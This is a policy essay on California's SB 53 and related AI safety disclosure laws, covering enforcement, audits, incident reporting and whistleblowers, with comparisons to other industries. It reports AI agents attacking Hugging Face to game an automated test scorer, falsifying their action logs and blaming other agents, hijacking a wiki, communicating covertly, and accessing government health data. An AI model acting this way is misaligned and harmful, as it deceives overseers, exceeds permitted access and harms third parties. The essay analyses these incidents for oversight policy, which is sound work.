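The older Unfair Competition Law probably suits the state better than SB 53. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, but Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. A misleading statement about the security of a test might also fall outside SB 53 if the test posed no risk of a catastrophe. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state doesn't normally have to prove that a company intended to deceive.

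The older law's fines are lower, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court found one violation for each of the roughly 80 incidents in which the state says OpenAI lost control of its agents, the two named defendants would together owe about $400,000. A court might also count each misleading statement, which could raise the total considerably. But an order to change how OpenAI tests models would probably matter much more to a company of its size.

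### Auditors, registers and embedded evaluators

Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow the law's requirements for their frameworks. The requirement applies from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The developer chooses and presumably pays the auditor, which gives the auditor some reason to please the developer.

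According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), the developer has 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. It must keep the full version for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards. If officials obtain the full report or the auditor's working papers, the public can't get them through a records request.

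An auditor with proper access could have discovered whether OpenAI's misalignment safeguards were in place. But it would have had to decide what the framework required, and OpenAI would have had a strong incentive to argue for its own interpretation. Audit results could also come out late. If a company released a model in February 2028 and received its audit report in December, it could wait until January 2029 to publish, by which time it might have replaced the model several times.

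In California, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify developers' safety practices. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer would have a defence if someone sued it over harm caused by its model. This would give companies a reason to seek outside scrutiny, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. Another 2025 bill, AB 1405, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The register would help the public identify auditors, but it wouldn't give auditors more access to the companies.

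California also needs enough people who can do this work. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* concludes that the state will have to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". That may be hard, because AI companies can hire away the experts who would otherwise check their claims. One of the report's own writers has moved to Anthropic, and one of its advisers has moved to OpenAI.

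In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a developer. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could notice a skipped safeguard while there was still time to delay a release, which an annual auditor might not. Their usefulness would depend on whether they could see internal models and messages, who paid them, and whether they could publish bad news without the company's permission. They would also be less independent if the company could end the arrangement after a critical report.

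A pledge like this is enforceable under SB 53 only if the company puts it in its framework. Refusing the evaluators access would then be a violation. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida's Attorney General has tried to compel third-party oversight by asking a court to stop OpenAI from continuing work on frontier models without it.

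### Does the law reward vague promises?

Johnston called the standard in SB 53 very low because companies write the plans they have to follow. One objection to this standard is that it makes the companies with the most specific plans the easiest to accuse. The Midas Project could bring its complaints because OpenAI had linked safeguards to a High rating and published numbered tiers. It would have had little to complain about if OpenAI had promised only to "manage risks appropriately".

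Some of OpenAI's later wording is consistent with this. The Frontier Governance Framework came out three months after the first complaint and includes several phrases that would help a lawyer defend the company. OpenAI uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and applies the framework to internal models only "in some cases". OpenAI might have written these phrases anyway, since companies used similar language long before SB 53.

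OpenAI separated its legal duties from some of its other promises, as Anthropic had done with its compliance framework. When it published the new framework, OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. This separation could let a company put only the minimum in the document that binds it and keep its detailed promises in one that doesn't. California could argue that the two documents belong together, because OpenAI writes that together they "describe OpenAI's practices", but the state might lose.

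The best reply to the objection is that readers can compare frameworks and mark down hedged commitments, as Stelling and colleagues did. A company that makes its framework vaguer therefore risks a lower score and some bad publicity, but it might well prefer those to a lawsuit.

Some of OpenAI's commitments have become vaguer, but others have become more specific. The new framework covers loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older one doesn't assess, and describes it in enough detail for outsiders to debate. On 16 September, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also published a framework for disclosing incidents of rogue behaviour. Reuters reports that OpenAI promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", which is much broader than the incident reporting SB 53 requires. Public pressure after an attack seems able to produce more specific promises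 even when the law gives companies a reason to avoid them.

Legislators could also limit vagueness by setting a minimum level of detail. The EU Code's rule on measurable risk tiers is probably one reason OpenAI has them. OpenAI used the same document for California, so California's Attorney General could enforce a promise that OpenAI may have written for European officials.

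## How did the AI incidents of 2026 come to light?

As far as outsiders can tell, SB 53 didn't require developers to report any of the best-known AI incidents of 2026. The public learned about them from a victim, the companies, journalists or independent researchers.

The table is based mainly on reporting by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, and on two articles, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) and *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). "Unclear" means that the information is not in the press accounts used for the table.

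| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When a government learned | When the public learned | Who disclosed it | Did a statute require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 8–13 July | 20 July, with early signs from May | By 16 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Not SB 53, according to Cal OES; perhaps EU rules |
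| Anthropic models breach three organisations | During tests dating back to April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic | Not SB 53, according to Mission Local |
| Meta agents get into outside systems | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 5 August | Meta | Not SB 53, according to Mission Local |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | May | Reportedly months before the public | Unclear | Early September | Independent researchers and Reuters | Not SB 53, according to Mission Local |
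| Google incident | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | September | The press, then Google | Unclear |
| OpenAI agents target the Australian government, two cases | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Second case around 1 October | OpenAI | Probably not SB 53 |

Most of the gaps are about when the developer knew of an incident and when a government learned of it. An incident report would normally help officials establish both dates, but California keeps its incident reports confidential, so the public might not learn the dates even if a report was filed.

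### Hugging Face announced the attack first

Hugging Face told the public about the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. According to Forlini, activity leading up to the attack began in May, and the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had also gone to law enforcement without knowing who was behind the agent.

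The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July. OpenAI found evidence against its own agents on 20 July and publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July.

By OpenAI's account, it did not know about the incident for most of the ten days before it told Hugging Face, and it went public within about a day of finding out. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* might give the impression that OpenAI withheld the news. A reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident would not have made OpenAI disclose it sooner. SB 53's 15 days would have ended on 4 August, and New York's 72 hours on 23 July.

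A duty to report earlier warning signs might have helped more. OpenAI admitted in its August report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a response sooner, and Mission Local reports that the company had detected irregular activity in May. If the law had required developers to report agents that reached the internet without permission, Cal OES might have learned of the problem before the attack, though it would have had to notice the report among many trivial ones.

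It is still unclear how much OpenAI's managers understood before July, partly because OpenAI limited the outside review. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. The analysis covered 7 to 13 July according to Forlini, or 26 June to 13 July according to Mission Local. Neither period includes May. At OpenAI's request, the researchers also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated the attack.

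METR still called the arrangement an excellent precedent, and it received about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and how they reasoned. The public therefore knows a great deal about the agents' behaviour but rather little about the decisions of the people running the test. Hugging Face had no reason to protect OpenAI, and Forlini found its account, published on 29 July, more technical than OpenAI's. But Hugging Face could see only what happened on its own systems.

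Congress also had trouble getting answers. On 9 September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details", according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. He sent the company 16 questions. SB 53 wouldn't have helped him, because it requires developers to justify redactions only in safety frameworks and transparency reports, not in accounts of incidents.

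### Why SB 53 didn't require a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local doesn't give his reasons, but the statutory definition largely explains his conclusion.

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, and there are no reports that the attack hurt anyone. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, but nothing published suggests losses near the scale of a catastrophic risk.

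Loss of control seems to describe exactly what happened, except that nobody was injured. *California’s SB 53*, the Future of Privacy Forum's guide to the law, describes this category as also covering major property damage, but the statute doesn't mention property there. Even if it did, a break-in that exposed data might not count as major property damage.

The remaining category, deceiving the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, doesn't require injury. Whether it applies is less clear than Snow's answer suggests.

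There is good evidence of deception. METR and Redwood found that the agents had tampered with the logs of their own actions, and that one lead agent often assigned the tampering to others. The agents were trying to convince an automated scorer that they had passed a cybersecurity test honestly, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI could argue that a scorer marks tests and isn't part of its safety controls or monitoring. The state could reply that a false log misleads everyone who reads it, including the staff responsible for safety.

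SB 53's exception for evaluations applies only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception itself, although Mission Local describes the law as covering incidents that happen outside an evaluation. The test, ExploitGym, was designed to measure whether a model can exploit software flaws, not whether it would falsify its records. OpenAI's lawyers might argue that a hacking test naturally invites a model to get round controls, but that seems a stretch when the controls are the developer's own.

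OpenAI's best argument would probably be that the deception didn't materially increase catastrophic risk, as the definition requires, because a model that lies to pass a test hasn't obviously made 50 deaths more likely. But the Attorney General could cite OpenAI's own statements about the attack. The Los Angeles Times reports that the company called it a "warning shot" and said it was evidence that capable agents can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed.

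Snow gave his answer 16 days before METR and Redwood published their findings on concealment. Cal OES may have had other information by then, but if it was relying on what OpenAI had made public, it may have ruled out the deception category before seeing the best evidence that it applied.

A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is sensible when a criminal breaks into an AI company, but less convincing here because the company's own models were the attackers. OpenAI apparently saw this gap too. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the amendment OpenAI proposed in August would require developers to monitor for conduct that could compromise a third party's confidential information.

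European officials may have had a right to a report even though Californian officials didn't, because the EU Code of Practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches. The European rules may not cover the unreleased research model that led the attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released, also took part. Any report OpenAI filed with the AI Office would be confidential.

### Would the vetoed bill have covered it?

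Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". He said critics had dismissed the risks as science fiction, and that "we were right, and the critics were wrong".

He is probably right about the bill. SB 1047 would have required developers to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. Its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, even if nobody was hurt. But the incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of "critical harm", so OpenAI could have made much the same argument about an exam.

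SB 1047's audits might have mattered more than its incident reports. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Mission Local that the bill could have led to mandatory audits and further measures to prevent losses of control. An auditor who examined OpenAI's test environment in the spring might have noticed that the monitoring was poor. But the annual audits would have begun only in 2026, so the first one might not have been finished by July.

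Governor Newsom's office answered that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the eight members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, said they had no regrets, and Khanna still thought federal regulation would be better. Wiener was running for Congress when he made his comments, so he had a political reason to remind voters of the veto.

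He also asked companies to act without waiting for legislators. On 4 September he joined Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the New York and Illinois laws, in calling for a voluntary industry pact to restrain the pace of development, with outside verification. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes them as expecting AI to advance faster than governments can act. All three had recently passed laws requiring disclosure.

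### The other incidents

Anthropic disclosed its breaches nine days after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face incident, and Meta followed six days later. The timing suggests that one company's disclosure prompted the others to search their records, or made it riskier for them to stay silent, but it doesn't prove either. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that the tests dated back to April. Anthropic may have known about some breaches for months or may have discovered them all in July.

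Google confirmed an incident in September, after press reports. Common Dreams lists Google with Meta and Anthropic among the companies that reported AI systems escaping supposedly isolated tests in 2026. The public can infer less about a company's openness from a confirmation like Google's than from an unprompted announcement, because staying silent is more embarrassing once journalists have reported the incident.

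The German wiki case is worse for OpenAI. Its agents hijacked the site in May, and Nolan writes that the company reportedly knew for months but said nothing until independent researchers revealed it. Reuters tied OpenAI to the site in early September, soon after the company published a 37-page report about Hugging Face. A company can therefore publish a detailed account of one incident while leaving the public unaware of another. Reuters also found that the agents had used more than ten other websites to communicate without permission.

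Around 1 October, OpenAI announced that it had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to "misaligned agent activity". The activity included a second case of its agents targeting the Australian government. According to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, the state's complaint describes unauthorised access to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. That would fit a portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but TheWrap doesn't name the country.

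If an AI agent opened a patient's medical records, the patient would want the organisation holding them to find out quickly, so that it could fix the security flaw and warn patients, but SB 53 wouldn't ensure this. Exposed health records don't usually cause death or bodily injury, so the incident probably wouldn't be reportable unless the deception category applied. Even when an incident is reportable, SB 53 doesn't require the developer to notify the organisation its model attacked. OpenAI's alerts to more than 100 organisations could be more useful to the victims than a confidential filing in California, but OpenAI decided when to send them.

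### What insiders said, and to whom

The safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January had raised her concerns inside the company. She opposed the launch of an "adult mode", according to the Wall Street Journal article that Sayidali and colleagues cite. They don't mention any report to a regulator.

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code could have protected her internal objection only if she alleged a breach of law, and it is unclear whether she did. The public apparently heard about her concerns only after she lost her job.

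Months before the Hugging Face attack, two other OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account comes from a letter by 20 House Democrats that cites the New York Times, as described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

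SB 53 may have protected the two employees, if their jobs qualified and the poor monitoring either posed a catastrophic danger or breached OpenAI's framework. Constantin doesn't report any retaliation against them. They seem to have needed managers to act on the warning, which SB 53's ban on retaliation can't ensure.

SB 53's anonymous internal channel might have helped a little by getting the two employees' warning to the directors, though it is unclear whether they used it. On 29 October, the date of the Democrats' letter, OpenAI said that when it replayed the events, its new monitors flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead. Engineers can detect an attack more easily when they already know about it, but the result suggests that the two employees were right about the monitoring.

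The Democrats also complained that OpenAI hadn't mentioned these warnings when it answered an earlier letter on 31 August. Members of Congress can get answers from a company more easily than most people, but they had to learn about these warnings from a newspaper.

The same letter includes questions about Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, the three researchers OpenAI fired in the autumn. OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. The three researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information under investigation concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company might have good security reasons to protect.

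Redwood was one of the two organisations OpenAI invited to study the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak says he was the company's technical contact for METR's investigation. He may therefore have had permission to share some things with outsiders but not others. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, writing before the researchers gave their account, said he knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside safety organisations and that there probably shouldn't be one. A researcher in that position would need to know exactly what the company had approved, because whistleblower laws are unlikely to protect her if she shares anything else.

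Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, went straight to the public. On 8 September he resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. The post has had more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He then spoke to Axios, CNN, the Wall Street Journal and WIRED.

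Coxon disclosed opinions and private conversations, but no new incident. He said colleagues who sounded calm in public were privately afraid that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that people at Anthropic spoke of "crunch time". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, publicly agreed that the fear was sincere and estimated the risk at more than 10% within a decade, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, and told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction.

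He wasn't alleging a breach of the law, and he placed the danger in future systems. Those two concessions would have made it hard for him to use SB 53's whistleblower clause even if he had gone to the Attorney General. He was closer to a public critic than a whistleblower, though the headline of Mills (2026), *Scoop*, calls him one. He also had less to lose than many employees. Mills, writing for Axios, reports that he left before his equity vested, after four of the required six months at Anthropic.

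On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders about AI regulation. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" but named no whistleblowers. They probably meant Coxon, among others, since he had resigned eight days earlier. Reuters had reported viral warnings from two researchers that week, so they may also have meant the other researcher. They could also have meant the January executive or Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024. They can't have meant the three fired researchers, who were dismissed later.

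The signatories used these accounts to argue for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits as a minimum. They mentioned whistleblower protection only among other measures that deserved Congress's attention.

### What the table leaves out

California Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" at OpenAI, according to Reuters. The table includes four OpenAI cases, about one in twenty of Bonta's count if all four are among the 80.

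Common Dreams reported that OpenAI and other companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, many more than the state counted. That figure includes attempts to get past safeguards as well as successful break-ins, so it can't be added to the state's count. The difference shows how much the number depends on how an incident is defined.

The missing cases are unlikely to be a random sample of all incidents. Hugging Face could detect an intruder on its own systems and announce the breach. When agents compromise only their developer's systems, as the state alleges happened at OpenAI, no outside victim can discover it. A company with weak monitoring may also find fewer incidents than a careful one, and so appear safer. OpenAI may be prominent in the table because its agents misbehaved more than others did, or because more people were investigating it.

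Nobody outside government knows how many confidential reports were made. In June, an OpenAI evaluator could have used the Attorney General's hotline, and a developer could have sent Cal OES an alarming summary about an unreleased model, and the public would not have heard of either. Bonta's office is now asking anyone with relevant information to contact it, so its case may eventually include evidence from insiders that the public doesn't know about.

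This also distorts the picture of the insiders. The people whose names became public had mostly resigned or lost their jobs. An employee who reported a danger to the Attorney General, kept her job and saw the company fix the problem would probably never appear in a newspaper.

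## What does the record of other industries show?

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and outsiders can't read what developers have filed under it. Other industries have decades of experience with published safety data, paid informants and confidential reports, and economists have measured some of the results. The best-studied cases involve factories, restaurants, heart surgeons and corporate fraud, none of which is much like frontier AI.

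The usual starting point is *Full Disclosure*, a 2007 book by the policy scholars Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil. They argue that publishing information changes behaviour only if several steps follow. People have to get the information when they are making a decision, understand it, and choose differently because of it. The company then has to notice and reduce the risk, instead of finding a cheaper way to improve its figures. A calorie count on a restaurant receipt fails at the first step, because the customer has already eaten.

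### Toxic chemicals by the pound

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Larger American plants that handle listed chemicals must report how many pounds they release each year, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures for each plant. The reporting rule doesn't limit how much a plant may release.

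The first figures, published in June 1989, seem to have surprised investors. The economist James Hamilton found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day. Over roughly the next decade, reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by nearly half. The inventory probably caused some of that decline, but it is hard to know how much. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and the reporting rule applied to the whole country at once, so there is no comparison group of similar plants that were not covered.

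Some of the reported reductions may also never have happened. Plants report their own releases and often estimate rather than measure them. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared reported air emissions with readings from the EPA's pollution monitors and found that large reported drops did not always show up in the readings. Monitors also pick up chemicals from other nearby sources, so a mismatch doesn't prove that a plant lied.

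They therefore tried a second test, based on a pattern called Benford's law. In many large sets of real-world figures, about 30% of the numbers begin with a 1 and under 5% begin with a 9. Figures that people have guessed or made up often don't follow this pattern, and neither did the plants' figures for lead. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) used the same kind of test in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* and found that the lead figures had become more accurate, which they call a puzzle.

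Errors can also make the air look more dangerous than it is. ProPublica sent a reporter to investigate apparently staggering health risks from industrial emissions in Portland, and found that the risks were not real.

EPA staff check some of the data by calling plants that report the largest releases or the biggest changes from the year before, according to the agency's *TRI Data Quality*. Even so, the EPA's Inspector General warned in 2019 that the published figures for public sewage works were inaccurate, according to infoDOCKET's *EPA's Inspector General Issues Management Alert* (2019). SB 53 doesn't require anyone in California to make similar calls about a transparency report.

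### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a letter grade in the window, and the rule took effect in January 1998. County inspectors had scored restaurants for years, so the main change was that diners could see the result.

The introduction of restaurant grades was close to an ideal experiment, because restaurants had little warning, inspectors visited at random times, and each of the county's 88 cities could decide whether and when to make display compulsory. Jin and Leslie's 2003 paper, *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, covered 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Inspection scores rose by about 5%. Before the grades, a restaurant that became cleaner earned no more money. Afterwards, compulsory display raised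 an A-grade restaurant's revenue by 5.7%, or nearly $15,000 a year on average, while a B-grade restaurant gained 0.7% and a C-grade one lost 1%.

Inspectors seem to have changed their behaviour too. An A required 90 points, and once the grades were public, a suspicious number of restaurants scored exactly 90. Jin and Leslie think inspectors were probably overlooking a violation when a restaurant would otherwise have just missed an A. Higher scores were therefore not enough to show that kitchens were cleaner, so Jin and Leslie looked at hospital records. They estimated that the grades cut admissions for food-related illness by 20%.

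Nearly 30 places around the world adopted restaurant grades after that estimate came out. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) report that officials or commentators cited it in 61% of the debates they could identify. The researchers had believed the estimate themselves, and found the problem with it while designing a randomised trial of grades for Seattle and the surrounding county.

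Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California shortly before the grades were introduced. Illness in Los Angeles had been falling since about 1994, as the outbreak faded. When they applied the original method to other Southern California counties, none of which had changed its grading rules, they got the same apparent benefit.

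The original model also relied on the assumption that, outside Los Angeles, food-related illnesses followed the same trend as other digestive disorders. They did not, and when Ho and colleagues dropped this assumption and used a better comparison group, they could no longer distinguish the effect of the grades from zero.

Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion in a reply, but conceded that the fall was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but it can't explain a decline that began about four years before the grades.

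Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so those still stand. Diners cared about the grades and restaurants responded, but there is little evidence that fewer people fell ill. This also weakens *Full Disclosure*, because Ho and colleagues point out that it treats the Los Angeles grades as the model of a successful policy. Its conditions for success are still sensible, but its best example is no longer evidence that meeting them prevents harm.

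Later work does support the point about timing and format. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, reports that posting hygiene scores online cut diners' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants' pages cut them by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second warning.

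### Surgeons who avoided sicker patients

New York began publishing death rates for coronary bypass surgery by hospital in December 1990 and by surgeon in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon examining a patient can see things that aren't recorded in a state database.

Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 fairly healthy patients, 1% of whom die, and 20 very sick ones, 10% of whom die. The overall death rate is 2.8%. If the surgeon turns away the sick patients, the rate falls to 1%, although the surgeon is no more skilled. Adjusting the rate for how sick the patients were would reduce this advantage, but only a perfect adjustment would remove it.

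Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) tested whether this happened. In *Is More Information Better?*, they used Medicare records of about 1.77 million elderly heart-attack patients from 1987 to 1994 to compare trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends elsewhere. They followed everyone admitted with a heart attack, including those who never had surgery, so that surgeons' choice of patients would not skew the comparison.

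After the report cards, bypass patients in the two states were healthier before surgery, judging by their earlier hospital bills, which fell by 4 to 5% relative to other states. The number of bypasses rose, but only among healthier patients. Sicker heart-attack patients returned to hospital with heart failure more often, with the rate rising by about 2.3 percentage points from a base of 9.4%, and their rate of second heart attacks rose by about half a point. Deaths among them rose in one version of the analysis but not the other.

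The published death rate among bypass patients fell by about one percentage point while the patients most in need of help were getting worse care. Someone looking only at people who had surgery would have concluded that care had improved.

Dranove and colleagues caution that they measured at most the first four years, and that in the longer run bad surgeons might leave and good ones might improve. They also found a benefit, since more of the sickest heart-attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which are probably better at treating them. As a remedy, they suggest reporting results for everyone with an illness, instead of everyone who had a particular operation.

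Keeping the results confidential might avoid the harm, but it might also remove the benefit. Healthcare Economist's blog post *Do Surgeons Strategically Select Patients to Improve Scores on Health Care Quality* (2012) draws on this study and another to argue that report cards affect both quality and the choice of patients only when the public can see them.

### Does publication work the same way for AI?

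The table compares the chain in *Full Disclosure* with two of these cases and with the documents that SB 53 requires.

| What has to happen | Restaurant grades | Toxics Release Inventory | Frontier AI documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users see the information when deciding | Yes, at the door | Sometimes; mostly journalists, investors and campaigners read it | Rarely; specialists read it at release |
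| They understand it | Yes, it is one letter | Pounds are easy to rank, but some chemicals are far more dangerous than others | Experts partly do; each company sets its own thresholds |
| They act on it | They eat elsewhere | They sell shares or put pressure on the company | They criticise the company or complain to the state |
| The company reduces the risk | Scores rose, but the effect on illness is doubtful | Reported releases fell, but not always measured pollution | Unknown |

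AI safety disclosures don't have to be as simple as the letter grades on Los Angeles restaurants. Diners need those grades because they have 20,000 restaurants to choose from and little time to compare them. There are few enough AI companies that expert readers can study a dozen safety frameworks in full, as researchers did for the scoring studies. But most of these experts aren't the companies' customers, so they have to influence the companies through newspapers, courts and legislators. That makes the Toxics Release Inventory a closer parallel than restaurant grades.

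The lack of a settled measure is a bigger problem. A pound of lead is the same at every plant, but two AI companies can mean different things by a "high" risk of cyberattacks. The grades in Los Angeles also came from neutral inspectors. If they were tempted to round an 89 up to a 90, a developer that both sets the threshold and runs the test must be at least as tempted.

A state could impose a standard test, but companies might then train their models to pass it. Phillip Leslie warned in an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that health insurers, if graded, might similarly change their behaviour to get the best grade even if the criteria were the wrong ones.

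AI developers can choose what to report on, much as the surgeons did. A company can keep its most dangerous model in-house and publish transparency reports only on the safer ones it releases. Unlike refusing to operate on a sick patient, which harms the patient, refusing to release a dangerous model is often what the public would want. The harm comes if the company keeps using the model internally with weak safeguards. Applied to AI, the remedy that Dranove and colleagues propose for surgery would mean reporting on every frontier model, released or not.

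Statistics are unlikely to show whether publication prevents AI catastrophes. Los Angeles County had between 309 and 431 hospital admissions a year for food-related illness in the period Jin and Leslie studied. Ho and colleagues found that even a 20% reduction would be hard to detect, because outbreaks make the numbers vary so much. No publicly known AI incident has killed 50 people, so there is no existing rate against which to measure a reduction. Researchers will have to study earlier steps, such as whether companies run more tests or delay more releases after they start publishing, though better paperwork might not mean less risk.

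### Who catches corporate fraud?

Fraud is the best place to study insiders, because many cases eventually become public and researchers can trace how. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) traces how all reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 came to light. The final version, published in 2010, covers 216 cases.

| Who revealed the fraud | Share of cases (2007 version) |
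|---|---|
| Employees | 19% |
| Regulators of the company's industry | 16% |
| Auditors | 14% |
| The media | 14% |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 6% |

The rest came from investors, analysts, competitors and others. The SEC, the main regulator of securities fraud, revealed fewer of these cases than journalists did. Employees did best because they had the information, although those who spoke up often suffered for it. In the 2010 version, 82% of the employees whose names were public said that their employer had fired them, forced them out or substantially changed their jobs.

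Dyck and colleagues used the False Claims Act to test whether money encourages employees to expose fraud. The Act lets someone who exposes fraud against the federal government sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. It matters mostly in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in other industries. Rewards apparently did not lead to more frivolous lawsuits.

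That is a large difference, but health care is unusual in other ways. A billing clerk can recognise a false bill more easily than an ordinary employee can recognise false accounts. The study also includes only frauds that somebody discovered, so its percentages don't show whether the SEC is good at deterring fraud or whether employees keep quiet about the worst cases.

In a later version of their paper, Dyck and colleagues conclude that financial rewards and access to information both make people significantly more likely to blow the whistle. The hope of a better reputation generally adds little incentive, except for journalists covering large cases.

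### Thousands of tips and 48 awards

Congress extended whistleblower rewards to securities fraud in 2010. The SEC now pays people a share of what it collects if their original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. The figures below come from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) and *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), and from *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out*, a summary by the law firm Carlton Fields.

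| Fiscal year | Tips | Tips without the two most prolific people | People awarded | Total awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 25,000 | About 11,000 | 47 | Over $255 million |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 15,000 | 48 | Over $60 million |

In 2025 there was one award for about every 560 tips, or one for every 310 excluding tips from the two prolific filers. These ratios make the programme look worse than it is, because investigations take years, so most of the 2025 awards were for older tips, and because a tip can help the SEC without leading to a penalty large enough for an award. The SEC's decisions on claims may be a better guide to a claimant's chances. It gave awards to 48 people and denied them to 275, so about one in seven succeeded.

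Whistleblowers may receive nothing even for a useful tip. In one 2025 case, a whistleblower explained complicated transactions to investigators and identified key witnesses, but received no money because the SEC hadn't collected any from the wrongdoers.

Awards have also become less predictable. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the SEC rejected all 24 claims it decided in the first three months of fiscal 2026, and that the 2025 total was the lowest since 2017. By August, awards for 2026 had risen to more than $88 million for 25 people, according to the same outlet, which campaigns for whistleblowers. The number of tips doesn't seem to have fallen so far, though potential whistleblowers may not follow the figures closely.

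None of this proves that the awards bring in tips from people who would otherwise have stayed silent. The SEC publishes how many tips it receives, but nobody can observe how many it would have received without offering awards.

The finding about access to information probably applies well to frontier AI, because employees are often the only people who can see an unreleased model or a skipped test. The mix of people who expose problems in other industries also looks similar to the mix in the AI incidents of 2026.

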